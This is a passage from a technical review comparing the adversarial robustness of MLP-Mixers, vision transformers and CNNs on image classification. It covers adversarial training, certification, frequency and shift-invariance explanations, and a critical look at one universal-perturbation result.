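With ten classes and α = 0.9, the gap is 0.75, which agrees well with the range of scores that Fu and colleagues measured. Without smoothing, training keeps pushing the scores apart. Fu and colleagues argue that the narrower range moves the points where the label changes, so following the gradient often fails to reach such a point within the perturbation budget. *Guidance Through Surrogate* (2022) also finds that label smoothing can hide useful gradients and inflate measured robustness.

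This doesn't settle the question for the Mixer, because Tang and colleagues used a much lower smoothing factor of 0.1, which gives a gap of about 9.1 with 1,000 classes. In Fu and colleagues' tests, label smoothing protected substantially against PGD only at factors above 0.3.

Tang and colleagues' shared training recipe already includes label smoothing at 0.1, yet the Mixer trained with it has a worst-case robustness of only 0.1% at the same budget level. If this is the smoothed Mixer that reached 8.3% under PGD, nearly all of the gain disappears under a wider set of attacks. But the worst-case score also includes attacks that limit the total change rather than the change per value, and these could have caused the drop. The gain probably arose at least partly because PGD failed to find adversarial examples that exist, and testing both Mixers with AutoAttack would show how much of it did.

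### Adversarial training

The most effective known defence is adversarial training, in which the network learns from attacked images. It looks for weights θ that keep the loss low even under the worst perturbation within the budget:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon}L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),y\big)\Big]$$

A few steps of PGD approximate the inner maximum for each batch of training images. Tang and colleagues trained ViT-B/16 and Mixer-B/16 on batches that were half clean and half attacked. They then applied several kinds of attack and counted an image as robust only if none succeeded. Their robustness scores cover only images that the network classified correctly before the attacks.

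| | ViT-B/16, ordinary (%) | ViT-B/16, adversarial (%) | Mixer-B/16, ordinary (%) | Mixer-B/16, adversarial (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 66.7 | 70.0 | 62.6 | 68.3 |
| Robust at the small budget (0.5/255) | 22.3 | 51.7 | 19.9 | 32.4 |
| Robust at the middle budget (2/255) | 0.1 | 22.3 | 0.1 | 13.5 |
| Robust at the large budget (8/255) | 0.0 | 7.6 | 0.0 | 7.2 |

The transformer gains much more than the Mixer at the small and middle budgets, but the two are almost level at the large one. Multiplying the scores by clean accuracy gives the share of all images that each model still classifies correctly under attack. At the small budget, this share rises from 14.8% to 36.2% for the transformer and from 12.4% to 22.2% for the Mixer.

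The rise in clean accuracy is unusual, since adversarial training normally reduces it. When Tang and colleagues trained on attacked images alone, ResNet-50's clean accuracy fell from 76.3% to 57.8% and ViT-B/16's from 66.6% to 60.1%. In the mixed batches, the attacked images probably acted as data augmentation, which the shared recipe lacked. A test on the transformer supports this, since mixed batches reduced its clean accuracy from 75.1% to 74.7% when the recipe already included strong augmentation. A well-trained Mixer would probably not become more accurate either.

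Adversarially trained Mixers also benefit from SAM. When Chen and colleagues added SAM to adversarial training, Mixer-B/16's clean accuracy rose by 11.1 points to 73.9%, and every other measure in the comparison improved by at least 10 points.

### Adversarially trained Mixers at standard budgets

The clearest AutoAttack result for an adversarially trained Mixer at a standard budget appears to come from Liu, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Relationship between Architectural Design and Adversarially Robust Generalization*. They trained 20 architectures on CIFAR-10 with the same settings, using PGD at 8/255. They then attacked the models at that budget and with two kinds of perturbation absent from training, one limited in Euclidean length (ℓ2) and the other in the sum of absolute changes (ℓ1). The last row shows how many images were still classified correctly under every attack.

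| | MLP-Mixer | ViT | DenseNet (CNN) | ResNet (CNN) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters (millions) | 0.68 | 9.78 | 1.12 | 23.52 |
| Clean accuracy, ordinary training (%) | 83.4 | 86.7 | 94.4 | 95.6 |
| Clean accuracy, adversarial training (%) | 62.9 | 78.8 | 83.2 | 87.9 |
| AutoAttack, 8/255 (%) | 31.8 | 38.0 | 44.0 | 45.4 |
| PGD, ℓ2 (%) | 29.3 | 30.9 | 22.6 | 17.5 |
| PGD, ℓ1 (%) | 36.5 | 39.3 | 21.9 | 15.9 |
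| All attacks (%) | 27.4 | 29.2 | 19.5 | 14.3 |

Under the kind of attack used in training, the CNNs are the most robust of the four networks and the Mixer the least, the reverse of the order in ordinarily trained networks. Much of the difference comes from clean accuracy, because all four keep about half of their clean accuracy under AutoAttack (48–53%). The Mixer also lost more clean accuracy through adversarial training than any of the other 19 architectures.

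The order reverses again under the unfamiliar attacks, where the Mixer does nearly as well as the ViT and much better than the CNNs. Liu and colleagues suggest that CNNs overfit to the attack they were trained on. They attribute the transformers' better results to attention, which leads to many weights close to zero. But the Mixer has no attention and is only 1.8 points behind the ViT when all attacks are counted together, so attention can't be the only source of this kind of robustness.

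Network size complicates the comparison, since this Mixer has about 1% of the parameters of Mixer-B/16. The DenseNet is closer in size to this Mixer and shows the same pattern as the ResNet, which suggests that size doesn't explain the reversal. But size may explain the Mixer's low clean accuracy, and a larger Mixer could do better under AutoAttack. Liu and colleagues' follow-up on ImageNet compares only a ViT and a ResNet. The ViT was again ahead, by 24.8% to 20.1% under all attacks, a smaller gap than on CIFAR-10.

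Convolution may even make adversarially trained patch-based networks more robust. In *RBFormer*, Cheng, Duan and colleagues (2023) added convolutions and a multi-stage layout to vision transformers and Mixer-type networks, and reported better robustness than the original designs on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Shao and colleagues, however, tested ordinarily trained networks and found that transformers with added convolutions were less robust than plain ones. The effect of convolution on robustness therefore seems to depend on how the network is trained.

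Newer defences change how a trained network computes its answer. In *Robustness Reprogramming for Representation Learning*, a modified version of the eight-block Mixer reaches 20.6% accuracy under PGD at 8/255 while losing less than one point of clean accuracy. *Test-Time Defense Against Adversarial Attacks via Stochastic Resonance of Latent Ensembles* reports a much larger gain for its Mixer, from 0.03% to 65.4% at the same budget. The Mixer results in both papers cover only PGD or FGSM. In the second paper, the defended Mixer's accuracy under FGSM stayed at 74% as the budget rose from 2/255 to 8/255. Even a robust model's accuracy normally falls as the budget grows, so the attack may not have accounted for the defence.

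### Certified robustness

An attack can only show that a network is vulnerable. A certificate proves that no perturbation of a given kind can change the answer for a particular image. Randomised smoothing, a common method, adds random noise to many copies of the image and returns the most frequent answer. If the noise has standard deviation σ, and the two most frequent classes have probabilities p_A and p_B, the answer can't change under any perturbation with a Euclidean length below

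$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$$

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.25, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, R is 0.32. In practice, the probabilities are estimates from a finite number of copies, so the guarantee holds with high probability rather than with certainty.

Shao and colleagues trained a separate denoiser for each network and applied this method with σ = 0.25. At a radius of 0.5, they certified 39.7% of images for a small ViT, 34.8% for ConvNeXt-S and 26.8% for ResNet-50. Part of the gap may come from the denoisers, which were harder to train for the ResNet. In their summary, they also credit transformers with better certified robustness than Mixers, but they report no certified results for a Mixer.

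For all-MLP networks, the closest evidence is the certificate against adversarial patches in *PatchCleanser*. Its masks overlap enough for at least one to hide the whole patch. For a patch 23 pixels wide, about 1% of the image, and six mask positions per side, the masks must be

$$s=\left\lceil\frac{224-23+1}{6}\right\rceil=34 \text{ pixels apart and } m=23+34-1=56 \text{ pixels wide}$$

If the network classifies the clean image correctly under every pair of masks, the defence provably returns the correct answer wherever the attacker places the patch.

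On ImageNet, ResMLP tolerated these masks about as well as the ResNet and less well than the ViT, so its certified accuracy compares the same way. With patches covering 2% of the image, certified accuracy is 53.8% for ResMLP, 53.0% for the ResNet and 62.1% for the ViT. On CIFAR-10, with patches covering 2.4%, the figures are 78.0%, 78.8% and 89.1%. Mixers have an advantage over ResNets under tiny whole-image perturbations, but ResMLP, a related network, doesn't show one under patch attacks. Nobody appears to have published a comparable certificate for an MLP-Mixer itself.

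## Why do the three architectures differ under attack?

Researchers have offered two explanations for why CNNs are less robust than MLP-Mixers and vision transformers to the smallest adversarial perturbations. One is that CNNs depend on fine detail, which an attacker can change unnoticed. The other is that CNNs recognise a pattern anywhere in the image, so an attacker can spread many faint copies of a misleading pattern across it. Both explanations have some experimental support, but neither fully fits the Mixer, and training can change robustness as much as architecture does.

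### Low and high spatial frequencies

Spatial frequency is how quickly brightness varies across an image. Clear sky and soft shadows consist mostly of low frequencies, while fur, sharp edges and noise contain high ones. The discrete cosine transform (DCT) rewrites each colour channel of a 224 by 224 image as a sum of 50,176 wave patterns, from uniform brightness to rapid alternation between neighbouring pixels. Each pattern has a coefficient that gives its strength, and the inverse transform (IDCT) turns the coefficients back into pixels.

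For example, a perturbation of four pixels in a row might split into

$$(3,-1,-1,3)=1\cdot(1,1,1,1)+2\cdot(1,-1,-1,1)$$

A low-pass filter would keep only the uniform part, (1, 1, 1, 1), and a high-pass filter only the varying part, (2, −2, −2, 2).

Shao and colleagues filtered complete perturbations in this way. They attacked each network with 40-step PGD, transformed the perturbation, set the unwanted coefficients to zero with a mask M, and added the rest to the original image:

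$$x_{\text{filtered}}=x_0+\mathrm{IDCT}\big(M\odot\mathrm{DCT}(x_{\text{PGD}}-x_0)\big)$$

The low-pass filter keeps a block of 32 by 32 coefficients, or 2% of the total, and the high-pass filter keeps a block of 192 by 192, or 73%. Neither filter keeps the remaining quarter, which presumably consists of patterns that vary quickly in one direction and slowly in the other, such as narrow stripes.

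### Which frequencies fool each network?

The table shows robust accuracy for different perturbation budgets. The last row is for a ViT-B/16 that takes ResNet features as input instead of raw image patches.

| Accuracy (%) | Clean | High only, 0.001 | High only, 0.003 | High only, 0.01 | Low only, 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 75.7 | 66.3 | 53.1 | 33.4 | 55.8 |
| Mixer-B/16 | 73.8 | 56.6 | 32.5 | 6.7 | 60.0 |
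| ResNet-50 | 77.6 | 47.7 | 17.1 | 3.3 | 59.0 |
| ViT-B/16 on ResNet features | 84.0 | 62.9 | 29.2 | 7.3 | 79.0 |

At a budget of 0.01, the low-frequency part of the perturbation does similar damage to the ViT, the Mixer and ResNet-50. The high-frequency part leaves the ViT with 33.4% accuracy and the other two with almost none, so the Mixer behaves much more like a CNN at this budget. At smaller budgets, it falls between the ViT and ResNet-50. At 0.003, the ViT keeps 70% of its clean accuracy under the high-frequency part, the Mixer 44% and ResNet-50 22%.

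Shao and colleagues conclude that ViTs are more robust because they learn fewer high-frequency features. The hybrid in the last row supports this conclusion, since adding convolutional layers in front of the transformer made it more accurate on clean images but much more sensitive to high-frequency perturbations. Both versions had the same pre-training data, so pre-training can't explain the change. Pre-training on about a billion images also didn't help a ResNet-50, which had 2.2% accuracy under the high-frequency part of the perturbation at a budget of 0.01.

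Shao and colleagues filtered each perturbation only after computing it, so the filtered results don't show how well a network would withstand an attack designed for low frequencies. When they raised the perturbation budget from 0.01 to 0.1, the Mixer's accuracy under the low-frequency part fell only from 60.0% to 59.8%. The same increase should reduce accuracy far more if the attack were restricted to low frequencies from the start.

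In this experiment, the Mixer's results for unfiltered perturbations match its AutoAttack results, not its PGD results, at all four budgets that the paper uses for both attacks. If the filtered perturbations also came from AutoAttack, the Mixer faced a stronger attack than the ViT and ResNet-50 did, which could exaggerate its weakness to high frequencies.

Benz and colleagues avoided this problem by filtering ordinary images instead of perturbations and measuring how quickly accuracy fell. When they removed high frequencies, CNNs lost accuracy fastest, and Mixers lost it faster than ViTs over a wide range of filter settings. When they removed low frequencies, ViTs lost accuracy fastest. Benz and colleagues judge the Mixers' overall trend to be closer to that of the CNNs. The test shows which frequencies a network uses to recognise objects, and these need not be the ones an attacker can exploit.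 Its results still agree with those of Shao and colleagues.

### Transformers have weak frequencies too

More recent work suggests that attacks on transformers use coarser patterns. *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) applied low-pass filters, which remove fine detail, to original images and to attacked images in which each pixel could change by up to 8/255. On CIFAR-10, CNNs classified the coarse versions of both about equally well. As finer detail was restored, their accuracy on the attacked images rose to about 40% and then fell to zero. Three transformers were already 10–20 points less accurate on the attacked images than on the originals when only coarse content remained.

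The frequencies at which a model is vulnerable also depend on its training. In adversarially trained CNNs, low and middle frequencies caused the damage, as they did in ordinarily trained transformers. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) finds that perturbations against an ordinarily trained ViT-B/16 use middle frequencies more than those against an adversarially trained one. Neither study tests a Mixer.

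### Why convolution may favour fine detail

A small filter always responds to a broad range of frequencies. A filter one pixel wide responds equally to all frequencies, while a filter as wide as the image can pick out a single wave. In *Local Convolutions Cause an Implicit Bias towards High Frequency Adversarial Examples*, Ortega Caro, Ju and colleagues (2020) argue that this limit on small filters pushes CNNs towards high-frequency features.

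One experiment used small networks trained on CIFAR-10 to separate two properties of convolution, small filters and shared weights. Adversarial perturbations against networks with both properties had a lot of high-frequency content. Perturbations against networks with equally small filters but separate weights at each position had less, especially when the networks were deeper, so small filters alone don't explain the high-frequency content.

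In another experiment, they hid a signal for the correct class in one frequency band of every training and test image. The networks had three hidden layers and no nonlinear steps:

| Accuracy (%) | Signal in low frequencies | Signal in high frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| Small shared filters | 100.0 | 98.5 |
| Small filters, separate weights | 100.0 | 54.7 |
| Image-wide shared filters | 100.0 | 41.0 |
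| Fully connected | 100.0 | 41.2 |

All four networks learned the low-frequency signal, but only the one with small shared filters made full use of the high-frequency signal. The fully connected network did no better on images with the high-frequency signal than on ordinary images.

On this account, the patch embedding may make Mixers and ViTs vulnerable to high-frequency perturbations, because it applies the same small filters to every patch. Ortega Caro and colleagues tested this in ViTs by giving each patch its own embedding weights. Perturbations against the changed networks had lower frequencies at all three patch sizes. Smaller patches, which mean smaller filters, led to higher frequencies. But PGD still fooled each of these networks at least 99.7% of the time, so changing the frequencies did not make them robust.

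A ViT-B/16 and a Mixer-B/16 have the same kind of patch embedding, so the embedding can't explain why only the Mixer was so sensitive to fine perturbations in Shao and colleagues' test. The theory would predict the opposite result, because the Mixer's token mixing spans the whole image and has separate weights for every position. Caro, Ju and colleagues (2024) report in *Translational symmetry in convolutions with localized kernels causes an implicit bias* that avoiding convolution, for example with transformers or "MLP-style architectures", reduces the high-frequency bias. If that includes Mixers, it is hard to reconcile with Shao and colleagues' results. However, Caro and colleagues measure how much of a perturbation lies in each frequency range, while Shao and colleagues measure which part of it causes errors.

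### How shift invariance can reduce the margin

The second explanation comes from *Shift Invariance Can Reduce Adversarial Robustness*, in which Singla, Ge and colleagues study a simple task. Each image has d pixels, all grey except one, which is either bright or dark. Grey is 0, bright is +1 and dark is −1. A linear classifier computes a weighted sum of the pixels, w·x, and classifies the image as bright if the sum is positive. If w has length 1, the size of this sum is the distance from the image to the decision boundary. This distance, called the margin here, is the length of the smallest perturbation that can change the classification.

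Suppose first that the dot is always at pixel k. The best classifier puts a weight of 1 on that pixel and 0 on all others. Its margin is 1, so an attacker has to erase the dot completely.

Now suppose that the dot can be anywhere and the classifier must always be right. Every weight must then be positive, and the margin is the smallest weight. Because the squares of the weights add up to 1,

$$d\,\big(\min_k w_k\big)^2\le\sum_k w_k^2=1,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \min_k w_k\le\frac{1}{\sqrt d}$$

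The margin reaches this limit only if all weights are equal, so the best shift-invariant classifier uses nothing but the sum of the pixels. For a 224 by 224 image, the margin is 1/224, or about 0.0045. To fool this classifier, an attacker can subtract slightly more than 1/50,176 from every pixel. The bright dot is still plainly visible, but the sum is now negative. (Singla and colleagues give margins of 2 and 2/√d because they measure the full gap between the two classes.)

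Small neural networks trained on this task behaved the same way. A fully connected network required perturbations of length close to 1, while a shift-invariant CNN required a length of only about 1/√d. Singla and colleagues also prove a version of the result for infinitely wide two-layer networks.

Real images contain more than one dot, so the effect could be far smaller in practice. The cleanest test on real data used handwritten digits and a network with one layer of image-sized filters. Singla and colleagues added wrap-around padding at the borders so that the filters could slide further, which raised the share of predictions that stayed the same after a random shift from 18% to 98%. The more shift-invariant versions were less robust to attack.

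The ImageNet results fit the same pattern. Two ViTs kept their prediction after a shift 84% and 78% of the time, compared with 87% and 88% for two ResNets with the same pre-training data, and the ViTs were more robust. This is weaker evidence because the networks also differ in many other ways.

Shift invariance doesn't always reduce robustness. In another experiment by Singla and colleagues, the two classes consisted of waves with different frequencies, and the perturbations needed to fool the CNN were about twice as large as those needed to fool the fully connected network (0.272 compared with 0.129). When the classes consisted of random patterns, the CNN was fooled by much smaller perturbations than the fully connected network (0.033 compared with 0.113). Shifting a wave doesn't change its frequency, so the shifted wave is no more like the other class. The researchers tentatively conclude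 that invariance is harmful when shifted versions of the two classes come close to each other.

### The stripe experiment

Benz and colleagues illustrate the idea with two training images, one with a vertical black stripe on grey and one with a horizontal stripe. They trained three networks with fewer than five million parameters each to tell the images apart. They then attacked the networks with C&W and with DDN, which also looks for the shortest successful perturbation:

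| Perturbation length | C&W | DDN |
|---|---|---|
| CNN | 12.55 | 17.36 |
| Fully connected | 25.06 | 25.39 |
| ViT | 27.82 | 59.99 |

The perturbation against the fully connected network was mainly a single stripe in the centre, in the direction of the other class. Against the CNN, it was a series of stripes across the whole image, as the shift-invariance argument predicts. If a network adds up evidence from m places, an attacker can replace one full-strength stripe with m stripes of strength 1/m, which reduces the perturbation's Euclidean length to 1/√m of the original. The ViT's perturbation consisted of square patches.

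The experiment shows how the mechanism could work but gives little evidence of how much it matters in practice. A network can't learn from two training images which features are useful in general, and all three networks are tiny. The CNN's perturbation is half as long as the fully connected network's, a much smaller difference than in the one-pixel example. The ViT's result also depends heavily on the attack. C&W found a perturbation less than half as long as DDN's, so the ViT's apparent lead over the fully connected network is small. Benz and colleagues call the link between shift invariance and the CNN's weakness vague, and they did not include a Mixer.

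### How well do these explanations fit the Mixer?

The Mixer, which has no built-in shift invariance, is more robust than ResNet-50 at very small budgets, as the second explanation predicts. But the margin argument depends on how invariant the trained network is, whether that invariance comes from the architecture or from the data. Gruver and colleagues found no significant difference in shift-equivariance between equally accurate CNNs, ViTs and Mixers. If a Mixer has learned to be as stable under shifts as a CNN, it should have lost the same margin.

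The two findings can still be compatible, because Gruver and colleagues tested only small shifts. In the one-pixel task, a linear classifier that must recognise the dot in m positions has a margin of at most 1/√m. For shifts of up to eight pixels in every direction, m is 17 × 17 = 289, so the margin is at most 1/17. Covering the whole image would reduce this limit to 1/224. A Mixer that is stable under small shifts but not large ones could therefore keep an advantage over a CNN. Testing this would require measuring both stability under large shifts and adversarial robustness on the same Mixers and CNNs.

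The frequency explanation fits the ViT's advantage over ResNet-50, but not the Mixer's close resemblance to ResNet-50 under high-frequency perturbations at a budget of 0.01. At smaller budgets, though, the Mixer falls between the other two models under high-frequency perturbations, as it does under unfiltered PGD.

The 16-pixel patches may explain some of the robustness that Mixers and plain ViTs share. Networks that process small neighbourhoods in their early layers tend to do worse under AutoAttack at a budget of 0.001. T2T-ViT-14, which repeatedly merges neighbouring tokens before its main transformer layers, reaches only 12.9% accuracy, and the ViT on ResNet features reaches 27.7%. The Mixer reaches 34.5% and ViT-B/16 39.8%. But some plain ViTs score lower than the Mixer, apparently because of how they were trained.

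### Activation functions and training recipes

Shao and colleagues tested four networks with essentially the same design as ViT-B/16 but different training:

| Training | Clean accuracy (%) | AutoAttack, 0.001 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DeiT recipe | 81.3 | 20.4 |
| Pre-training on ImageNet-21k | 75.7 | 39.8 |
| DeiT recipe, with a CNN as teacher | 81.8 | 42.7 |
| Sharpness-aware minimisation | 76.7 | 59.8 |

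The 39-point range is nearly twice the 21-point gap between the Mixer and ResNet-50, so even a large difference between two public models can come from training alone.

In *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, Bai and colleagues reduced this problem by training a ResNet-50 and a small DeiT for the same number of epochs, which gave them almost equal clean accuracy. Under AutoAttack with a perturbation size of 0.001, the transformer's accuracy was 22.1% and the ResNet's was 17.8%. The two networks still used different optimisers and augmentation, so even this small gap isn't necessarily due to architecture.

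Augmentation mattered much more in another attack, which places up to four textured patches on an image. The small DeiT kept 47.7% accuracy and the ResNet-50 only 19.7%. When Bai and colleagues trained the ResNet-50 with CutMix, which pastes part of one image onto another, its accuracy under attack rose to 49.1%. Adding RandAugment raised it to 52.4%.

The activation function, the simple nonlinear step between layers, is another possible cause. ResNet-50 uses ReLU, while ViTs and Mixers use GELU, which has no sharp corner at zero. Bai and colleagues changed only this function in a ResNet-50 and trained it on attacked images with a budget of 4/255:

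| Adversarially trained network | Clean accuracy (%) | AutoAttack, 4/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 with ReLU | 66.8 | 26.4 |
| ResNet-50 with GELU | 67.4 | 35.5 |
| Small DeiT with GELU | 66.5 | 35.5 |

GELU closed the entire gap. Bai and colleagues attribute this to its smoothness, since abrupt changes in ReLU's gradient weaken adversarial training. This reason applies less to ordinary training, where GELU doesn't seem to be enough. ConvNeXt-S, a CNN with GELU and several other features borrowed from transformers, did hardly better than ResNet-50 under AutoAttack at 0.001.

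The evidence therefore best supports training as the explanation for much of the difference in overall robustness, and early convolution as the explanation for the CNN's sensitivity to fine detail. The Mixer's sensitivity to fine detail still lacks a good explanation. Its training data may be responsible, since Shao and colleagues' Mixer was trained only on ImageNet, while the plain ViTs in their frequency test were pre-trained on ImageNet-21k. Repeating that test with a plain ViT and a Mixer trained on the same data with the same recipe, and attacked in the same way, would show whether token mixing is responsible.

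## Does one perturbation fool an MLP-Mixer on almost every image?

Benz and colleagues found that adding one fixed pattern to every image made two MLP-Mixers misclassify more than 95% of them, even when the pattern came from a completely different network. If this is right, Mixers have a serious weakness that CNNs and vision transformers don't share. But the result looks odd in several ways, and nobody appears to have repeated it. In the closest later experiment, similar patterns fooled a Mixer on only about a quarter to a third of images.

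### One pattern for all images

Most attacks compute a new perturbation for each image. A universal perturbation is one pattern δ that the attacker adds to every image. Ye, Cheng and Huang (2022), in *FG-UAP*, define the attacker's goal as

$$\max_{\delta}\;P_x\big[C(x+\delta)\neq C(x)\big]\quad\text{with}\quad\lVert\delta\rVert\le\epsilon$$

where C(x) is the label that the network gives to image x. The probability is called the fooling rate.

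*Comparative Evaluation of Recent Universal Adversarial Perturbations in Image Classification* (Weng, Luo and colleagues, 2023) describes the original way to find such a pattern. The attacker goes through a set of images. For each image on which the current pattern doesn't fool the model, the attacker computes the smallest addition that would change the label, adds it to the pattern, and clips the result to the budget. This continues until the pattern fools the model on enough of the images. Other methods train a second network to generate the pattern. Ye and colleagues used only 32 images to make a pattern that fooled ResNet-50 on 93% of the ImageNet validation set.

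A universal perturbation can usually change each pixel value by up to 10/255, which is large compared with what an attack tailored to one image needs. Changing every value in a 224 by 224 image by this much gives a perturbation with a Euclidean length of about 15. DeepFool fooled Mixer-B/16 with an average length of 0.34.

An attacker makes a transferred perturbation on a source model and then tries it on a different target model. Using the same transferred perturbation on every image is a very practical attack, because the attacker needs no access to the target and no computation for each new image. At 10/255, the perturbation also survives when the image is saved in an ordinary file.

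### Patterns from eight networks

Benz and colleagues generated one universal perturbation on each of eight networks, with a budget of 10/255, and tested each perturbation on all eight. The table gives the attack success rates for six of the targets. Its top row gives the share of images each network misclassifies without a perturbation, based on the paper's clean accuracies.

| Source of the pattern | Mixer-B/16 | Mixer-L/16 | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/16 | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 |
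|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pattern | 13.8 | 20.0 | 9.3 | 10.7 | 16.3 | 7.0 |
| ViT-B/16 | 95.7 | 96.0 | 93.9 | 32.7 | 46.4 | 37.2 |
| ViT-L/16 | 95.6 | 95.6 | 42.1 | 84.8 | 41.6 | 31.7 |
| Mixer-B/16 | 98.6 | 96.7 | 16.6 | 14.9 | 43.3 | 30.6 |
| Mixer-L/16 | 96.3 | 98.9 | 15.2 | 13.7 | 38.7 | 26.0 |
| ResNet-18, extra data | 95.4 | 95.6 | 12.6 | 12.1 | 56.6 | 56.5 |
| ResNet-50, extra data | 95.3 | 95.6 | 11.8 | 11.9 | 46.8 | 46.6 |
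| ResNet-18 | 95.7 | 95.7 | 13.5 | 11.6 | 93.7 | 63.3 |
| ResNet-50 | 95.4 | 95.6 | 12.2 | 12.0 | 63.4 | 91.9 |

A universal pattern fools the network it was made for on 85–99% of images, so all three families are vulnerable to patterns made specifically for them. The families differ when the pattern was made for a different network. Patterns from CNNs and Mixers fool the two ViTs on about 12–17% of images, and patterns from ViTs and Mixers fool ResNet-50 on 26–37%. Every pattern fools the Mixers on more than 95% of images.

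These rates presumably include images that the network misclassified from the start, as they do in the paper's other attacks. If so, patterns from CNNs and Mixers make the ViTs misclassify only 1–8% of the images they originally got right. For ResNet-50 and patterns from the other two families, the figure is 20–32%. Excluding the original errors makes almost no difference to the Mixers' rates.

The table's non-Mixer results agree well with independent results from Ye and colleagues, who used a different method at the same perturbation budget. Their ResNet-50 pattern fooled DeiT-B, which has the same design as ViT-B/16, on 12.7% of images, and their DeiT-B pattern fooled ResNet-50 on 37.4%. The corresponding figures in the table are 12.2% and 37.2%.

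### Why the source should matter

How often a pattern succeeds normally depends heavily on which network it was made on. Patterns made on other networks fool ResNet-18 on 39% to 63% of images. But the six patterns from ViTs and CNNs all fool Mixer-B/16 on 95.3% to 95.7%, a difference of about four images in the 1,000-image test set.

One possible reason is that the Mixers really do fail under almost any pattern of this size. Another is that something went wrong in the evaluation. Suppose that a Mixer had accuracy a in this experiment before anyone added a pattern, and that a pattern spoils a share t of its correct answers. The success rate is then

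$$s=1-a(1-t)$$

Mixer-B/16 normally classifies 86.2% of these images correctly, so a success rate of 95.4% means that the pattern made it misclassify 95% of those. If a mistake in the pipeline had reduced normal accuracy to 6%, a pattern that spoiled only 25% of the correct answers would give about the same success rate. Such a mistake would also hide the differences between sources. If the share of correct answers spoiled ranged from 15% to 35%, the success rate would range only from 94.9% to 96.1%.

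This calculation shows only that an error could have produced the numbers. The Mixers' accuracies elsewhere in the paper are normal, so any error would have to be confined to the universal attacks. The images and labels also can't have been completely mismatched, since about 4% of answers were still correct, far more than guessing would give.

Wrong input normalisation alone probably doesn't explain the collapse to 6%, although it is an obvious possibility because Mixer weights need different normalisation values from most CNNs. Morrison and colleagues may have made this mistake, and their Mixer-B/16 still classified 72.5% of clean images correctly. The mistake would also increase the contrast of the image and the pattern by the same factor, so the pattern wouldn't become stronger relative to the image. The collapse would require a more drastic error, such as pixel values on the wrong scale.

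### Perturbations made for single images

The same paper contains evidence against the idea that any pattern of this size fools a Mixer. Benz and colleagues also transferred perturbations that they had computed separately for each image, with a larger budget of 16/255:

| Success rate (%) | Mixer-B/16, universal | Mixer-B/16, image-specific | ViT-B/16, universal | ViT-B/16, image-specific |
|---|---|---|---|---|
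| From ResNet-50 | 95.4 | 28.4 | 12.2 | 17.7 |
| From ResNet-18 | 95.7 | 28.9 | 13.5 | 18.2 |
| From ViT-L/16 | 95.6 | 45.7 | 42.1 | 90.9 |
| From Mixer-L/16 | 96.3 | 80.3 | 15.2 | 27.7 |

The Mixer's results in the image-specific columns look ordinary. Attacks made on another Mixer transfer to it best, followed by those made on a ViT and then those made on ResNets. After correction for initial errors, the ResNet-50 attack makes 17% of the Mixer's correct answers wrong, compared with 9% of the ViT's.

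So a perturbation that may be 60% larger usually leaves the Mixer's answer unchanged. The comparison is imperfect because an image-specific attack can fit the source model so closely that little of its effect carries over to other models, while a universal pattern has to work on many images and tends to be more regular. The Mixer withstands some perturbations of this size, but it could still be weak against regular patterns in particular.

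Other results on image-specific attacks also look unremarkable. In *Attacking Transformers with Feature Diversity Adversarial Perturbation*, Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2024) found that attacks made on transformers transferred better to Mixer-B/16 and a ResMLP than to ResNets. They attribute this to the perceptrons that transformers and MLP-based networks share. This gives the Mixer a moderate disadvantage against attacks made on transformers, but it doesn't explain why universal perturbations made on CNNs would work just as well.

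### Has anyone repeated the result?

An earlier workshop paper by the same group, Benz, Zhang and colleagues' *Robustness Comparison of Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer to CNNs*, has the same image-specific transfer figures for these networks but no universal attacks. It concludes that the Mixer's robustness generally lies between that of the ViT and the CNN. The longer paper added the universal experiment and kept this conclusion. Benz and colleagues write that they have "no clear explanation" for the Mixers' results.

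Later papers have cited this finding more often than they have tested it. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability of MLP-Mixer* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) mentions it as background, but its experiments use image-specific attacks generated on Mixers. Research on universal perturbations has continued with other architectures. *Data-free Universal Adversarial Perturbation with Pseudo-semantic Prior* (2025) evaluates its patterns on common CNNs, and *Improving Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Dynamic Maximin Optimization* (2025) also generates patterns on ViTs and transfers them to CNNs.

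Nakka and Alahi (2025) come closest to a replication in *NAT*. They compared five attacks that train a generator network to produce perturbations. All five trained their generators against VGG16, an older CNN, with a perturbation budget of 10 on the scale from 0 to 255. Their own attack, NAT, trains each generator to disrupt a single channel inside VGG16. The fooling rate counts only changed predictions, so initial errors don't inflate it.

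| Fooling rate (%) | Mixer-B/16 | ViT-B/16 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAP | 24.6 | 17.5 | 49.6 |
| CDA | 27.8 | 16.8 | 52.2 |
| BIA | 31.7 | 19.2 | 55.7 |
| LTP | 26.3 | 11.7 | 68.5 |
| NAT, one generator | 32.4 | 18.0 | 89.1 |
| NAT, any of 40 generators | 66.1 | 43.8 | 97.8 |

The Mixer is easier to fool than the ViT but much harder than the ResNet. Nakka and Alahi count an image as fooled if any of 40 generators succeeds, yet their rate for the Mixer is 66%, far below the 95% that Benz and colleagues report for a single pattern. Each generator alone fools the Mixer on 25–43% of images, according to Nakka and Alahi's supplement. They used the timm library's standard Mixer-B/16, which classified 77.0% of their 5,000 test images correctly. Benz and colleagues measured a similar 76.5% on the full validation set, so both groups may well have used the same weights.

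The experiment isn't a strict replication, because a generator can produce a different perturbation for each image. The difference may be small in practice, since Nakka and Alahi observe that LTP and BIA produce nearly the same pattern for every image, and Weng and colleagues list GAP among the universal methods. VGG16 was also not one of the eight sources in the 2021 study, but the source made almost no difference there, so a pattern from VGG16 should have worked too. The results are hard to reconcile with a general weakness to fixed patterns and make an error in the 2021 evaluation more likely.

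### Checks that would settle the question

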